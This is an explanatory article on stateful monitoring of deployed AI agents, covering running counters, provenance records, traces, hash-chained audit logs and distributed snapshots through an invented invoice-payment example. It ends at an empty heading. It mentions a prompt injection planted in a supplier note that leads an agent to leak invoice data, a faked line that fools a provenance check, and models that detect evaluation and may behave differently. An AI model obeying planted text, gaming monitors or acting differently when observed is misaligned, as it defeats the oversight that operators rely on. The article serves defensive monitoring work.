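# Stateful monitoring of deployed AI agents: consistency and accountability across tool calls and model hand-offs

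## What is stateful monitoring of an AI agent?

Stateful monitoring is a way of supervising an AI agent while it works. An agent consists of a language model and the software that runs it. It pursues a task by calling tools in a loop, and the tools let it send emails, edit files or move money. A stateful monitor is a separate program that records the agent's steps and checks that record before allowing the next one. Many safeguards examine each step by itself, so they can miss harm caused by a series of steps that each look acceptable.

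Stateful monitoring has become pressing because agents now work for longer and act on real systems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, a July 2026 post, describes models that may work on their own "over hours, days, or even weeks". During limited internal use of one such model, the company saw failures that it had missed in pre-release testing. It paused access, then restored it with new safeguards, including monitoring of whole trajectories. Runs of that length are still unusual. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that the median turn of Claude Code, its programming agent, lasts about 45 seconds, though the longest one in a thousand turns had grown from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months.

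A growing share of agent tools are "action" tools, which edit files, run code or make transactions. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, put that share at 27% in November 2024 and 65% in February 2026. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows a similar rise, from 24% to 65% of monthly tool downloads. Downloads are a loose proxy for use, but the upward trend is clear enough.

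### An invented example: two models that pay suppliers

A hypothetical company uses two language models to pay its suppliers. Model A reads incoming invoices and hands each case to model B, which makes the payments. Under the company's rules, any payment above £5,000 needs a person's approval, and no supplier may receive more than £10,000 in one day. One Tuesday, a supplier sends three invoices for £4,000 each.

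Model B has no direct access to the bank. To make a payment, it writes a text request called a tool call, in this case "pay this supplier £4,000". The harness, which is the code around the model that builds its prompt, executes its tool calls and manages its memory, then carries out the request. Because the request passes through the harness before it reaches the bank, the harness is the natural place to check it.

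A stateless check uses only the current tool call. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) gives typical rules: refuse a transfer above some amount, restrict the agent to a list of permitted tools, ask the user before any deletion. The invented company's check compares each payment with £5,000. A stateful monitor also uses a record of earlier steps. For the daily limit, that record can be just one running total for each supplier, reset to zero at midnight.

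| Payment to the same supplier | Stateless check: above £5,000? | Day's total if paid | Monitor with a counter: above £10,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| £4,000 at 09:10 | No, passes | £4,000 | No, passes |
| £4,000 at 11:40 | No, passes | £8,000 | No, passes |
| £4,000 at 15:05 | No, passes | £12,000 | Yes, blocked |

With the stateless check alone, £12,000 leaves the account without an alarm. A lower threshold would not fix this. If the company required approval for every payment above £3,000, it would catch these three payments, but four payments of £2,900 could still move £11,600 without approval, and staff would have many more harmless payments to approve.

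*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes the general procedure as a cycle of intercepting, evaluating and committing, which the counter follows closely. Suppose the supplier has already received a total of *T* today and model B requests a payment of *x*. In this procedure, the monitor suspends the call and computes the state that would result from it, here *T* + *x*. If the result is above £10,000, the monitor blocks the payment, discards the projected total and sends the agent an explanation so that it can try something else. Otherwise, the harness makes the payment and *T* + *x* becomes the new total. Because the monitor discards the projection, blocked payments don't count towards the total. If *T* was £8,000 before the blocked payment, it is still £8,000 afterwards, so a £2,000 invoice from the same supplier can go through that afternoon.

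*Agenra* (2026) presents a language for writing such rules. Its basic monitor works the same way and assumes that calls arrive one at a time. If calls overlap, even this counter can fail. Two payments of £4,000, checked at the same instant against a total of £4,000, would each give £8,000, so both would pass and bring the total to £12,000.

### The vocabulary, applied to the example

A run is one execution of a task from first request to finish, including the work of every agent involved. At the invented company, the task is to process the day's invoices, so one run covers everything A and B do that Tuesday. The trajectory is the sequence of steps the agents actually took. In this case, A opened an invoice, looked up the order and passed the case to B, which paid it. The trace is the record of that trajectory, and it may be incomplete. If the harness logs B's tool calls but not A's, the trace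 starts with the payment and omits the invoice.

Context is the text available to a model when it chooses its next step. For B, that means the company's instructions, the case from A and the results of B's own recent calls. State is everything that carries over from one step to the next: context, session history, stored memory, standing permissions and the condition of the outside systems. The £8,000 that the supplier has already received is part of the state even if it doesn't appear in B's context.

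State also has to last through long pauses. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three more weeks for the goods. The monitor must still have a record of the manager's decision when the goods arrive.

In a hand-off, A passes a case to B, together with some of its context. Compaction replaces older context with a shorter summary once the context has grown too long. For example, after a hundred invoices, the harness might replace the first eighty with a paragraph. Provenance is the recorded origin of a piece of data. The supplier's account number may have come from the company's own register or from an email, and the difference matters because anyone can write an email.

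An approval is a person's recorded permission for a proposed action, including its scope and duration. For example, a finance manager might approve one payment of £6,500 to one named supplier, valid until Friday. A snapshot is a record of the states of several agents and the messages in transit between them. A snapshot taken at noon might show that agent A has finished invoice 31, agent B is waiting for approval of invoice 28, and invoices 29 to 31 are in the queue between them.

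If B then pays the wrong account because A misread a digit, failure attribution means tracing the failure from B, where it appeared, back to A, where it began. Accountability, by contrast, exists when others can make an identifiable person or organisation explain an action and bear its consequences, as when the finance director has to answer to the owners for the lost money.

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless runs on which a monitor raises an alarm. Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, through a monitor with five general rules, each of which required an approval before some kind of risky action. The rules fired on 70.1% of the successful attacks, but also on 36 of 123 harmless runs, a false-alarm rate of 29.3%. This was largely because a stateful monitor needs a record of the facts its rules depend on, and AgentDojo's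 traces contain no approvals. Every payment therefore counted as unapproved, and although the monitor could take earlier steps into account, it did no better than a list of risky actions.

### Monitoring, testing and audit

In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) define monitoring broadly as any type of measurement, continuous or not, once a system is in "at least partial working operation". A monthly count of errors would qualify. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), this stage also includes correcting an agent's behaviour after observing and assessing it in its live environment. Srikumar and Nguyen want monitoring to detect failures and allow intervention "before things go wrong". The stateful monitoring in the invoice example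 fits this last, narrower definition.

Testing before release is separate from monitoring, and it can miss problems that nobody thought to test for. The invented company might run both models on a few hundred old invoices with the payment tool disconnected and learn that A misreads one supplier's layout. It would discover a problem with repeated invoices only if someone thought to include them in the test. Even a good test result doesn't guarantee good behavior later. Rao and colleagues note that a model can behave differently on identical input, and that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may act differently in use.

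Audit happens after the agent has acted. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause catastrophe, describes audit as making it possible to reconstruct decisions and incidents. An auditor who reads the company's trace in April can establish that £12,000 went out on one Tuesday in March, and the company can then change its procedures or ask for money back. The analysis also says that a warning must reach someone or something with the power to respond. By that standard, a counter that only writes to a log nobody opens until April is useful for audit but does little monitoring.

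The field draws these distinctions more loosely. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) uses "auditing" for evaluation after release in general. In *Stateful Monitoring and Responsible Deployment of AI Agents*, Biswas (2025) applies "stateful" mainly to the agents and defines monitoring as the ability to find out where a process stands and whether anything unexpected has gone wrong. Monitoring in this sense tracks progress, whereas the counter is used to decide whether an action is permitted.

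Some engineers would rather restrict agents in advance, by isolating them from other systems and limiting what they can do, than monitor them. Srikumar and Nguyen reply that such constraints assume one can predict the failures, and that monitoring is for the failures nobody predicted. This is only partly true of the counter, because somebody at the company had to foresee the need for a daily limit, though nobody had to foresee how the agents would exceed it, whether through three invoices, a duplicated message or a supplier's fraud.

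### What a memory of the run makes it possible to check

The most direct benefit of stateful monitoring is that it can check totals and the order of calls. *Agents as Software* (2026) gives an example similar to the supplier limit, in which an agent makes several purchases for a customer and the monitor must track the total to keep it within the customer's budget. For order, Kekatos and colleagues describe a recorded case in which an agent searches a database, reads a record, obtains confirmation for a deletion and then deletes. Their rule does not fire because the confirmation came first. If the agent had deleted before obtaining confirmation, the rule would have fired, even though each call taken alone would have been identical.

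A monitor with memory can also check whether instructions and data are preserved in a hand-off. Suppose the purchasing manager tells model A not to pay a certain supplier until it has replaced some broken parts. A's message to B has fields only for the supplier's name, the amount, the account number and the due date, so the instruction is left out. B pays £4,000. The payment is below the approval threshold and the day's total is well under the limit, so the counter doesn't stop it. To catch the error, a monitor would need to record what the manager told A and compare it with what reached B. A single model can also lose an instruction. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and trained the new model specifically to improve on this.

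Data can also carry a restriction that is not visible when the data are used. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the auditor. An instruction planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so only the file's history reveals the violation.

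The company also needs to link each action to the person who authorised it. For a payment of £6,500, it needs to know that an approval existed, who gave it, and that it covered this invoice and this amount. Smith's *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments* reports that in October 2026 Visa and the billing companies BILL and Billtrust announced a pilot in which agents complete business payments without human authentication. According to The Paypers' *Visa, BILL and Billtrust pilot agentic B2B payments*, the buyer still approves the invoice beforehand, and the system ties each payment to that approved instruction and to the specific invoice. This is the companies' own account of the pilot's design, and there is no evidence in it yet of how well the link works. Elsewhere the link is weaker. Rao and colleagues note that identifiers for agents are neither standardised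 nor mature. Even a perfect identifier would name only the software that made a payment, so the company would still have to find the person who authorised it.

Solving one of these problems does not solve the others. A flawless counter would still have let the disputed £4,000 through. A hand-off that carried every instruction word for word would still allow £12,000 of payments in a day if nothing added them up. Even a monitor that did both correctly could not show who had authorised what if six people shared one approver's login.

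Hossain and colleagues found some experimental evidence that even the technical parts of monitoring cannot replace one another. Their monitor keeps a cumulative record of resources, recipients and permissions, and a separate record of which files derive from which. It also stores the user's original restrictions and compares each proposed action with them. They tested it on 80 scripted situations in which the next action would complete a violation that could be detected only from the history. The full monitor caught 69 of them, or 86.2%. It caught 48 without the file record, 30 without the comparison with the user's restrictions, and only 16 without the cumulative record. Removing the comparison with the user's restrictions also raised false alarms from 5 to 15 out of 120 harmless cases. The researchers planted the violations themselves, as five variants each of 16 basic attacks, so the percentages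 are less exact than they look, but the fall from 69 to 16 is far too large to be explained by that.

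## What must be recorded about a run?

A stateful monitor needs only one running total to enforce the invented company's daily limit. It needs much more information about the run to check whether an approval covered a payment, or whether the purchasing manager's instruction reached model B, and that information is spread over several programs.

### Traces and spans

Engineers usually record work that passes through several programs as a trace made of spans. A span records one operation's name, start and end times, and details such as which model or tool took part. In an agent's trace, a span might cover a model call, a tool call or a hand-off. Each span has its own identifier and also contains the identifier of its parent, the span that started it. All the spans of a run share one trace identifier.

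The trace of a single payment at the invented company might contain these spans, with the identifiers shortened to one digit:

| Operation | Span | Parent | Program that records it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process Tuesday's invoices | 1 | none | Harness |
| Model A reads the invoice | 2 | 1 | Harness |
| A hands the case to model B | 3 | 1 | Harness |
| B chooses its next step | 4 | 3 | Harness |
| Tool call: pay supplier £4,000 | 5 | 3 | Harness |
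| Send the payment to the bank | 6 | 5 | Payment service |

The payment service is a separate program and can't look up the harness's identifiers, so the harness has to send them with the request. The usual format is a line of text named traceparent. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), part of the specification of a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, gives the example 00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01. The first two digits are the format version, the next string is the trace identifier, and the one after that is the identifier of the calling span. The final 01 means the caller is keeping its own record of this trace.

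When the payment service receives this line, it keeps the trace identifier, gives its own operation a new span identifier and records the caller's span as the parent. Both programs later send their finished spans to a trace store, which groups them by trace identifier and uses the parent identifiers to rebuild the tree. If the payment service ignores the line, it starts a new trace. Both operations are still recorded, but nothing connects the payment to the invoice.

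A practitioners' account published by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) describes agents that produce a span for every model call, tool execution and delegation. The team sends spans in the background so tools don't have to wait for the trace store. If the store is unreachable, the team loses spans, but the agents keep running.

That is a sensible choice for debugging, but it would be a poor basis for the supplier limit. If the span of the 11:40 payment went missing, a monitor that rebuilt the day's total from the trace would get £4,000 instead of £8,000 and let the 15:05 payment through. The CNCF account also describes a separate append-only record of every tool call, governance decision and memory operation. Programs can add entries to it but can't change old ones. A monitor needs a record like this, and the harness should write the entry before it makes the payment.

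### What the common standards cover

Two programs can join their spans correctly and still use different names for the same thing. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for traces and other operating data, publishes naming conventions to prevent this. Its *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* cover model calls, agent operations, model inputs and outputs, and metrics. According to a version history by Greptime (2026), a database company, successive releases added details of tool calls, conventions for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a span for document retrieval and an operation for whole workflows.

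The conventions are still unfinished. In June 2026 the project moved them to their own repository. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that, as of 21 August, they had the status "Development" and no official release. One release replaced the field gen_ai.system with gen_ai.provider.name, but programs already using the older conventions keep using them by default. If the company's harness uses the new name and its payment service uses the old one, a monitor that queries only one name gets only part of the record.

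MCP has built-in standards for both logging and tracing. The Model Context Protocol (2024) already had a standard format for log messages with severity levels, which a tool server could send to the agent's software. The July 2026 version also reserves traceparent and two related names in the metadata of each request. Several programs were already sending trace identifiers this way, and according to the Model Context Protocol proposal behind the change, different spellings of the name would break traces. With the names fixed, one trace can follow a tool call from the agent's application to the tool server and on to whatever that server calls, according to the release notes of the Model Context Protocol (2026). Taken literally, then, the summary of Duraphe's article *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, published by the privacy association IAPP in September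 2026, is wrong that MCP "lacks built-in tracing and logging standards".

Both features are limited, however. The Model Context Protocol's *Logging* page marks the log messages as deprecated. They will remain for at least a year after the July release, but new software should not adopt them. A server may send them only if the client asks for them in its request, and even then it may send none. The maintainers refer developers to OpenTelemetry. They consider its general tools mature, but its conventions for AI are not. Trace identifiers are also optional.

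MCP reserves no metadata field for an approval or for the person who authorised a call. A request can contain the name and version of the software that sent it, but the protocol doesn't verify them, and the specification warns developers not to base security decisions on them. Duraphe is therefore right to begin by asking whether an organisation can find out what its agent did and who authorised it. Programs can use MCP to join their records, but whoever builds the agent decides what those records contain.

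The July version also removed sessions from MCP. A server must now treat every request independently, even when two arrive over the same connection. If the payment service has to link three payments to one run, each request must contain an explicit identifier for that run. Removing sessions makes tool servers easier to operate at scale, but a monitor can't reconstruct a run from the connection, so someone has to design a record that links the calls.

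### Eight transfers between four stores

A parent identifier shows which operation started another, but not which data each operation used. In the invented trace, span 5 shows that B paid the supplier after a hand-off from A. An auditor can't tell from the span whether the account number came from the company's register or from an email.

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, try to close this gap by recording each time the harness moves state from one place to another. They divide an agent's state into four stores. The working context is the prompt and the KV cache, which holds the intermediate results that the model's server keeps for text it has already processed. Session history is the full transcript of one run. Persistent memory lasts across runs, and the environment is everything the agent acts on, such as files, web pages or bank accounts.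 The harness keeps approvals and the audit log outside all four stores, where the agent can't modify them.

They identify eight kinds of transfer, including the hand-off from one agent to another, which they call delegation:

| Transfer | What happens | Main contents of the record |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Outside data enter the context, as when A opens an invoice | Source, labels, hash of the text, the tool call that produced it |
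| Context assembly | The harness loads rules, tool descriptions and memories into the prompt | Hashes of each item, and which written rules have an enforcing control |
| Compaction | A summary replaces the first eighty invoices | Identifiers and user constraints kept or dropped, pointer to the full transcript |
| Memory write | A saves a supplier's new address for later runs | Source, writer, labels, result of any verification |
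| Consolidation | The harness merges several memories about one supplier | Source entries, their authority, entries replaced or revoked |
| Action | B makes a payment | Tool, arguments and their origin, approval, number of times used, time |
| Rollback | The harness restores an earlier state after an error | Versions restored, effects already committed |
| Delegation | A hands a case to B | Task, origin and labels of the data, permissions passed on, result returned |

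Shah and Kathrotia trace failures at these points to three faults. A transfer can let in unchecked content, lose part of the content while rewriting it, or restore an earlier state incompletely. After an incomplete rollback, the KV cache may still contain cancelled steps that are gone from the transcript. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which these leftover steps changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 audited cases. A trace of prompts and tool calls would not reveal this, because the request did not include the discarded text.

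Context assembly should be recorded for a similar reason. Companies often write security rules into an instruction file that the agent reads at the start of a run. In a study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, 84–96% of such rules had no matching control in the harness, so they worked only if the model followed them. A record that lists each rule beside its control, if it has one, would show the company which rules the harness doesn't enforce.

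### One record: model A hands a case to model B

All eight transfers use one record format with six groups of fields. The record below is an invented example for the disputed £4,000 invoice, which the purchasing manager had told A not to pay until the supplier replaced some broken parts. A segment is a piece of text with its own identifier.

| Group of fields | Contents for this hand-off |
|---|---|
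| 1. Position in the run | Delegation; step 212; Tuesday's session; 14:52:07; hash of the previous record |
| 2. Actor and authority | Model A, acting for the finance manager; may have invoices up to £5,000 paid; no approval attached |
| 3. Inputs | Segment 88: invoice, from an email, untrusted. Segment 90: order, from the company's own system, trusted. Segment 91: purchasing manager's message, trusted. A hash and a sensitivity label for each |
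| 4. Outputs | Segment 97: supplier, amount, account number and due date for B; untrusted; hash, sensitivity label and pointer to the full text |
| 5. Checks and constraints | B's authority does not exceed A's: pass. Labels carried over: pass. Constraint in force: no payment to this supplier until it replaces the parts |
| 6. Saved versions | Empty, because only actions and rollbacks use this group |

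The harness has to write this record, since a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. In the invented case, both checks that Shah and Kathrotia list for a delegation passed, but neither caught the missing instruction. A person or a further check can find the omission only by comparing the constraint in group 5 with the text of segment 97. Shah and Kathrotia prescribe a comparison like this for compaction, and the case suggests that hand-offs need it too.

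Tracing the account number depends more on the identifiers. When B makes the payment, the action record lists segment 97 among its inputs. An auditor can look up the record that produced segment 97, find segment 88 there, and continue to the observation record, which shows that the invoice came from an email.

If mixed text such as segment 97 always takes the label of its least trusted part, nearly every case that A sends to B will count as untrusted, because nearly every case begins with an email. A monitor that blocked payments based on untrusted data would block almost all payments. Shah and Kathrotia describe the same problem with summaries and suggest, among other remedies, recording the origin of each claim separately. The company could then mark the account number as trusted if A took it from the register, even though the due date came from the email.

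The origin must also be hard to fake. Kekatos and colleagues fooled a simple provenance check by planting one line that looked like a directory entry. To prevent this, they trusted a value only if it answered a lookup the agent had actually made. The record must therefore list the tool call that returned a segment as its source, regardless of any origin stated in the text.

Existing traces contain only some of the information in the six groups. Shah and Kathrotia find that OpenTelemetry's spans record times, component roles and tool-call identifiers. The spans lack trust and sensitivity labels, the list of constraints that a summary dropped, and the number of times the agent has used an approval. The harness can add these to ordinary spans, so a company wouldn't need a second tracing system. Shah and Kathrotia built all eight kinds of record into a working prototype and tested it on 240 scripted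 runs, but not yet on agents in production.

### Hash chains

The first group of fields contains the hash of the previous record. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns text of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same text always gives the same string, changing a single character gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

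Suppose that *r*₁ is the record of the hand-off, *r*₂ the record of the £4,000 payment and *r*₃ the record of the bank's confirmation. Starting from an agreed value *h*₀, the harness calculates:

*h*₁ = SHA-256(*h*₀, *r*₁)

*h*₂ = SHA-256(*h*₁, *r*₂)

*h*₃ = SHA-256(*h*₂, *r*₃)

Each hash depends on the current record and on the hash before it, so *h*₃ depends on the whole history. If someone changes the amount in *r*₂ to £400, an auditor who recalculates *h*₂ gets a value that doesn't match the one stored in the third record. Swapping two records or removing one from the middle also causes a mismatch.

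A careful forger would also recalculate *h*₂ and *h*₃, making the chain consistent again. The auditor can detect this only if they have a copy of the original *h*₃ that the forger couldn't reach, or if the harness signs its records with a key the forger doesn't have. With the outside copy, the auditor can also detect that records have been cut from the end of the log. If the third record is removed, the first two still form a valid chain, but it ends in *h*₂ instead of *h*₃.

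Shah and Kathrotia describe Agent Flight Recorder, a system that can publish such copies at intervals on a public ledger. On artificial workloads, it detected edited, deleted and reordered records, as well as forks, in which two versions of a log continue from the same point.

With a safe copy of the latest hash, an auditor can confirm that the records up to that point are the ones the harness wrote, in the original order. Those records may still be wrong, for example because the harness's clock was off or it wrongly labelled an email as trusted. The chain also doesn't reveal actions that were never logged. If B paid through a program that the harness doesn't record, the log would show no gap.

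Shah and Kathrotia list such side channels as an open problem, along with attackers who flood the log with events. They also assume that nobody has taken over the harness and that the operator doesn't rewrite the store. The assumption about the operator is reasonable for faults and outside attackers but weaker for accountability, because the operator may have the most to gain from changing the record after an expensive error. In that case, a copy of the hash held by an outsider matters more than the chain.

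### What recorded runs leave out

Kekatos and colleagues checked how much of this information existing collections of agent runs contain. They examined the 6,899 AgentDojo runs of GPT-4o and two other collections, STAC and R-Judge. STAC consists of 483 recorded attacks, each built from a chain of tool calls that look harmless individually. R-Judge has 571 records of agent behaviour, labelled safe or unsafe.

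| Information in the record | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | 0 of 6,899 | 6 of 483 | 2 of 571 |
| Recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| Object of the action | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Real timestamps | None | None | None |
| State before and after the action | None | None | None |
| Whether the action can be undone | None | None | None |

The researchers found these approvals by searching tool names, so they might have missed permissions that users gave in ordinary language. For STAC, they also searched the users' messages, and the count rose from 6 to 39 with a strict search and to 70 with a loose one. Permission must come before a harmful step to justify it, and it did in only three chains.

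A better search wouldn't find any approvals in AgentDojo. Each run contains exactly one user message, which sets the task, and the agent then works alone until it finishes. The user never gets a turn to approve a proposed action. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that adding an approval field to such a benchmark would achieve nothing, because the field would always be empty.

They found a contrast in τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves airline and retail customers and must get their confirmation before changing anything. The customer averages about seven turns per run. In 1,039 of 1,980 runs (52.5%), the customer gave permission in words before the change, always in reply to an agent message that contained no tool call. The share was between 46% and 66% for both kinds of business and both models tested. A language model simulates these customers, so the figure doesn't measure how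 carefully real people approve changes. It does show that runs can contain approvals when the customer has a chance to give them.

The 52.5% figure also understates how often permission was present when it was needed, because some runs contain no change to approve. About 88.7% of the runs include a change, and permission came first in roughly 59% of those. In the rest, either the agent didn't ask or the customer agreed in words that the search didn't match. A proper approval field would distinguish these two cases.

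Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for every event in a trace: timestamp, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval_id, session_id, state_before, state_after and trust_domain. For the blocked payment at 15:05, the object would be the invoice and the recipient the supplier. The source would be wherever the account number came from, and trust_domain would show whether to trust that origin. If the state were the supplier's daily total, state_before and state_after would both be £8,000, because the monitor blocked the payment.

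The researchers consider all twelve fields easy to record, since the harness has the information when it calls a tool. This is plausible for most of the fields, but the two state fields may take more work. The harness gets the result of an action only after the tool returns, and an outside system may not report its full state without a further request. The schema is also narrower than Shah and Kathrotia's. It describes events such as tool calls and has no place for the constraints that a summary dropped.

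None of these collections shows what companies record about their own agents. Researchers built AgentDojo and STAC to measure whether attacks succeed, which didn't require approvals or timestamps. The survey matters mainly for testing, because records without approvals can't be used to show how well a monitor that relies on them works, however well it might perform at the invented company.

MCP lets a server request input from the user in the middle of a tool call. Earlier versions kept a connection open while the server waited for the reply. In the July 2026 version, the server responds that it needs more input, such as a reply to "Delete 3 files?". The agent's software collects the reply and sends the original request again with the reply attached. The harness could record both messages under one approval identifier. However, the server receives the reply from the agent's software and has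 to rely on that software to have asked a person.

### Storage and privacy

Records made of identifiers, hashes and labels are small. Shah and Kathrotia estimate 512 bytes each, or about half a megabyte for a run with a thousand transfers. A million such runs a day would produce about half a terabyte. Their prototype averaged 524 bytes per record over 20,000 transfers. Writing a record and making the simple checks typically took 12 to 22 microseconds, or about 82 for a compaction, where the program compares the text before and after. Most of the delay comes from checks that need another model call, such as whether a summary still contains a constraint in different words.

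The original content takes far more space. If each transfer involved 20,000 characters of plain text, the originals for a thousand transfers would fill about 20 megabytes, forty times the size of the records. For agents that work through a screen, Shah and Kathrotia estimate hundreds of megabytes to several gigabytes per thousand transfers. The harness can often fetch a file again later, but a web page may change within a minute, leaving the screenshot as the only evidence of what the agent saw.

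Companies can reduce storage by keeping full records of only some runs. A sample is enough to estimate average delays, but not to check the supplier limit or investigate a missing payment, because the records needed may be among those discarded. Storing cropped images, or only the parts of the screen that changed, is a safer way to save space.

A complete log also contains a lot of private information. The invented company's log would contain account numbers, suppliers' emails and the names of the managers who gave instructions. The MCP specification forbids credentials and personal identifying information in log messages. The CNCF account recommends removing sensitive data from tool outputs before logging them, because people will search the audit record during every investigation. But an investigator may need those details to find out who was paid and who ordered the payment.

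As a compromise, Shah and Kathrotia split the record. The full text goes into an encrypted or access-restricted store, and the main log contains hashes of it. An ordinary hash offers little protection for short identifiers. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, so anyone could hash them all and look for a match. They therefore suggest keyed hashes, which nobody can calculate without a secret key. An auditor can then see that two payments went to the same account without seeing its number. This substitution doesn't work for images, so the company has to black out any personal details in them before storing them.

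Splitting the record also makes deletion easier. The company can erase an old email from the restricted store without breaking the hash chain, because the chain contains only the email's hash. An auditor who obtains a copy of the email from elsewhere can still check that it is the one A read. Without a copy, the auditor can see that A read something on that Tuesday, but not what it was. Shah and Kathrotia add that the company must keep any part of a transcript that fed into the agent's persistent memory for as long as that memory exists. If A saved a supplier's address three years ago and still uses it, the company must keep the email that contained it in the store.

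## How can one tell where a run of several agents stands?

An operator checking how far a run has got has a harder job than an auditor reading the records after it has ended, because the agents are still working and their logs are still growing.

Suppose the invented company now runs models A and B on separate computers, each with its own harness, clock and log. Biswas gives four reasons why nobody can see the whole of such a run at one instant. No observer has access to everything, and if another firm supplies B, it may refuse to let anyone look inside the model. Messages take time, so A's state may change before a request to record the state reaches B. Agents may choose their helpers as the work proceeds, so nobody has a full list of participants in advance. The outcome also depends on outside conditions, such as whether a flight still has free seats, so the operator can't work out the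 state of the run from its plan.

### One invoice and two logs

A sends invoice 31 to B at 10:00:00, and B receives it at 10:00:03. What the operator finds depends on where she stops reading each log:

| A's log, read up to | B's log, read up to | Where invoice 31 appears to be |
|---|---|---|
| 09:59:59 | 09:59:59 | With A |
| 10:00:01 | 10:00:01 | Sent but not received, so in the queue |
| 10:00:04 | 10:00:04 | With B |
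| 10:00:04 | 09:59:59 | Sent but not received, so in the queue |
| 09:59:59 | 10:00:04 | With both A and B, which is impossible |

At 10:00:01, A's log shows that A has sent the case, but B's log doesn't yet show that it has arrived. If the network doesn't lose messages, the case must be in the queue between them. An operator who forgets the queue might conclude that the case is lost and tell A to send it again, and B might then pay twice.

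In the last row, B has received a case that A has not sent, which is impossible. The row above it shows a possible state, even though its two readings are also five seconds apart, because a case can be sent and not yet received.

Stopping both logs at the same time doesn't help if the clocks differ. If B's clock is five seconds slow, B logs receiving the message at 09:59:58, two seconds before A's timestamp for sending it. An operator who stops both logs at 09:59:59 again sees a message that was received but not sent.

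### Happened-before

Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined an order of events that needs no clocks. An event *a* happened before an event *b*, written *a* → *b*, in three cases only:

1. Both belong to the same process, and *a* comes first.
2. *a* is the sending of a message, and *b* is the receipt of that message.
3. There is an event *c* such that *a* → *c* and *c* → *b*.

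If *a* happened before *b* (*a* → *b*), then *a* could have influenced *b*. If neither happened before the other, they are concurrent. At the company, A sent invoice 31 before B paid it. If A opens invoice 32 while B is paying invoice 31, the two events are concurrent, regardless of their timestamps in the logs.

Counters can preserve this order even when clocks are wrong. Each harness raises its counter at every event and attaches the current number to every message, and the receiving harness moves its own counter past that number. If A sends invoice 31 as its event 7 while B's counter is at 3, B logs the receipt as event 8, even if B's clock is slow. So if *a* → *b*, *a* always has the smaller number. But a smaller number doesn't prove that an event came first, since B's event 3 may be concurrent with A's event 7.

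A central log doesn't solve the problem if it lists entries in order of arrival. Lamport describes a process that sends a request to a central scheduler and then a message to a second process, which then sends its own request. The second request can reach the scheduler first. Similarly, A could report a dispute to the log and then write to B, but B's later report of a payment could reach the log first.

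A snapshot is consistent if it includes everything that happened before each event in it. The impossible picture breaks this rule because it shows that invoice 31 was received but not that it was sent.

### The Chandy–Lamport algorithm

The classical way to take a consistent snapshot comes from *Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985), which won the 2014 Dijkstra Prize in distributed computing. Chandy and Lamport compare the task to photographing a sky full of migrating birds. It takes several photographers, who can't all take their pictures at the same instant, and the birds keep moving.

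The algorithm uses a special message called a marker, which has no effect on the work itself. At the company the harnesses would exchange the markers, and the language models would never see them. Suppose B's harness starts a snapshot while invoice 31 is on its way:

1. At 10:00:01, B's harness records B's state (invoice 31 not received) and sends A a marker before any further message.
2. At 10:00:04, the marker reaches A. A's harness has not yet recorded anything, so it records A's state at once (invoice 31 sent) and notes that the queue from B to A is empty. It then sends a marker to B, again before any further message.
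3. At 10:00:06, that marker reaches B. B's harness records the queue from A to B as every message that arrived after it had recorded B's state and before the marker. Invoice 31 arrived at 10:00:03, so it belongs in the queue.
4. The harnesses send their parts to one place, where a program puts them together.

The same rules apply with more agents. Each harness records its agent's state when it starts the snapshot or receives its first marker, then sends one marker along each outgoing channel. It has finished when a marker has arrived on every incoming channel.

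The markers rule out the impossible picture because messages arrive in the order sent. If A sends a case after recording its state, the case arrives after A's marker, by which time B's harness has recorded B's state. Let *n* be the number of messages A sent to B before recording its state, and *m* the number B received before recording its own. In a consistent snapshot, *n* ≥ *m*, and the queue holds messages *m* + 1 to *n*. If A sends one message per invoice, *n* is 31 and *m* is 30 in this snapshot, and the queue holds invoice 31. In the impossible picture, *n* is 30 and *m* is 31.

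A consistent snapshot may still describe a state that never occurred. Suppose B finished paying invoice 30 at 10:00:02 and A opened invoice 32 at 10:00:03. The snapshot shows B still paying invoice 30 and A with invoice 32 already open, which were never true at the same time. The two events were concurrent, so they could have happened in the other order. Chandy and Lamport prove that the run could always have passed from its state at the start of the recording to the recorded state, and from there to its state at the end.

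The proof assumes a fixed set of processes, connected by channels that deliver every message in order. Each process must also record its own state in one indivisible step, which *Asynchronous Checkpoint for Eventually Consistent Databases* (2025) describes as a shortcoming for large databases. A harness could probably record an agent's state this way between two tool calls. The assumption of a fixed set is harder to meet when agents recruit other agents during a task.

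### Biswas's scheme

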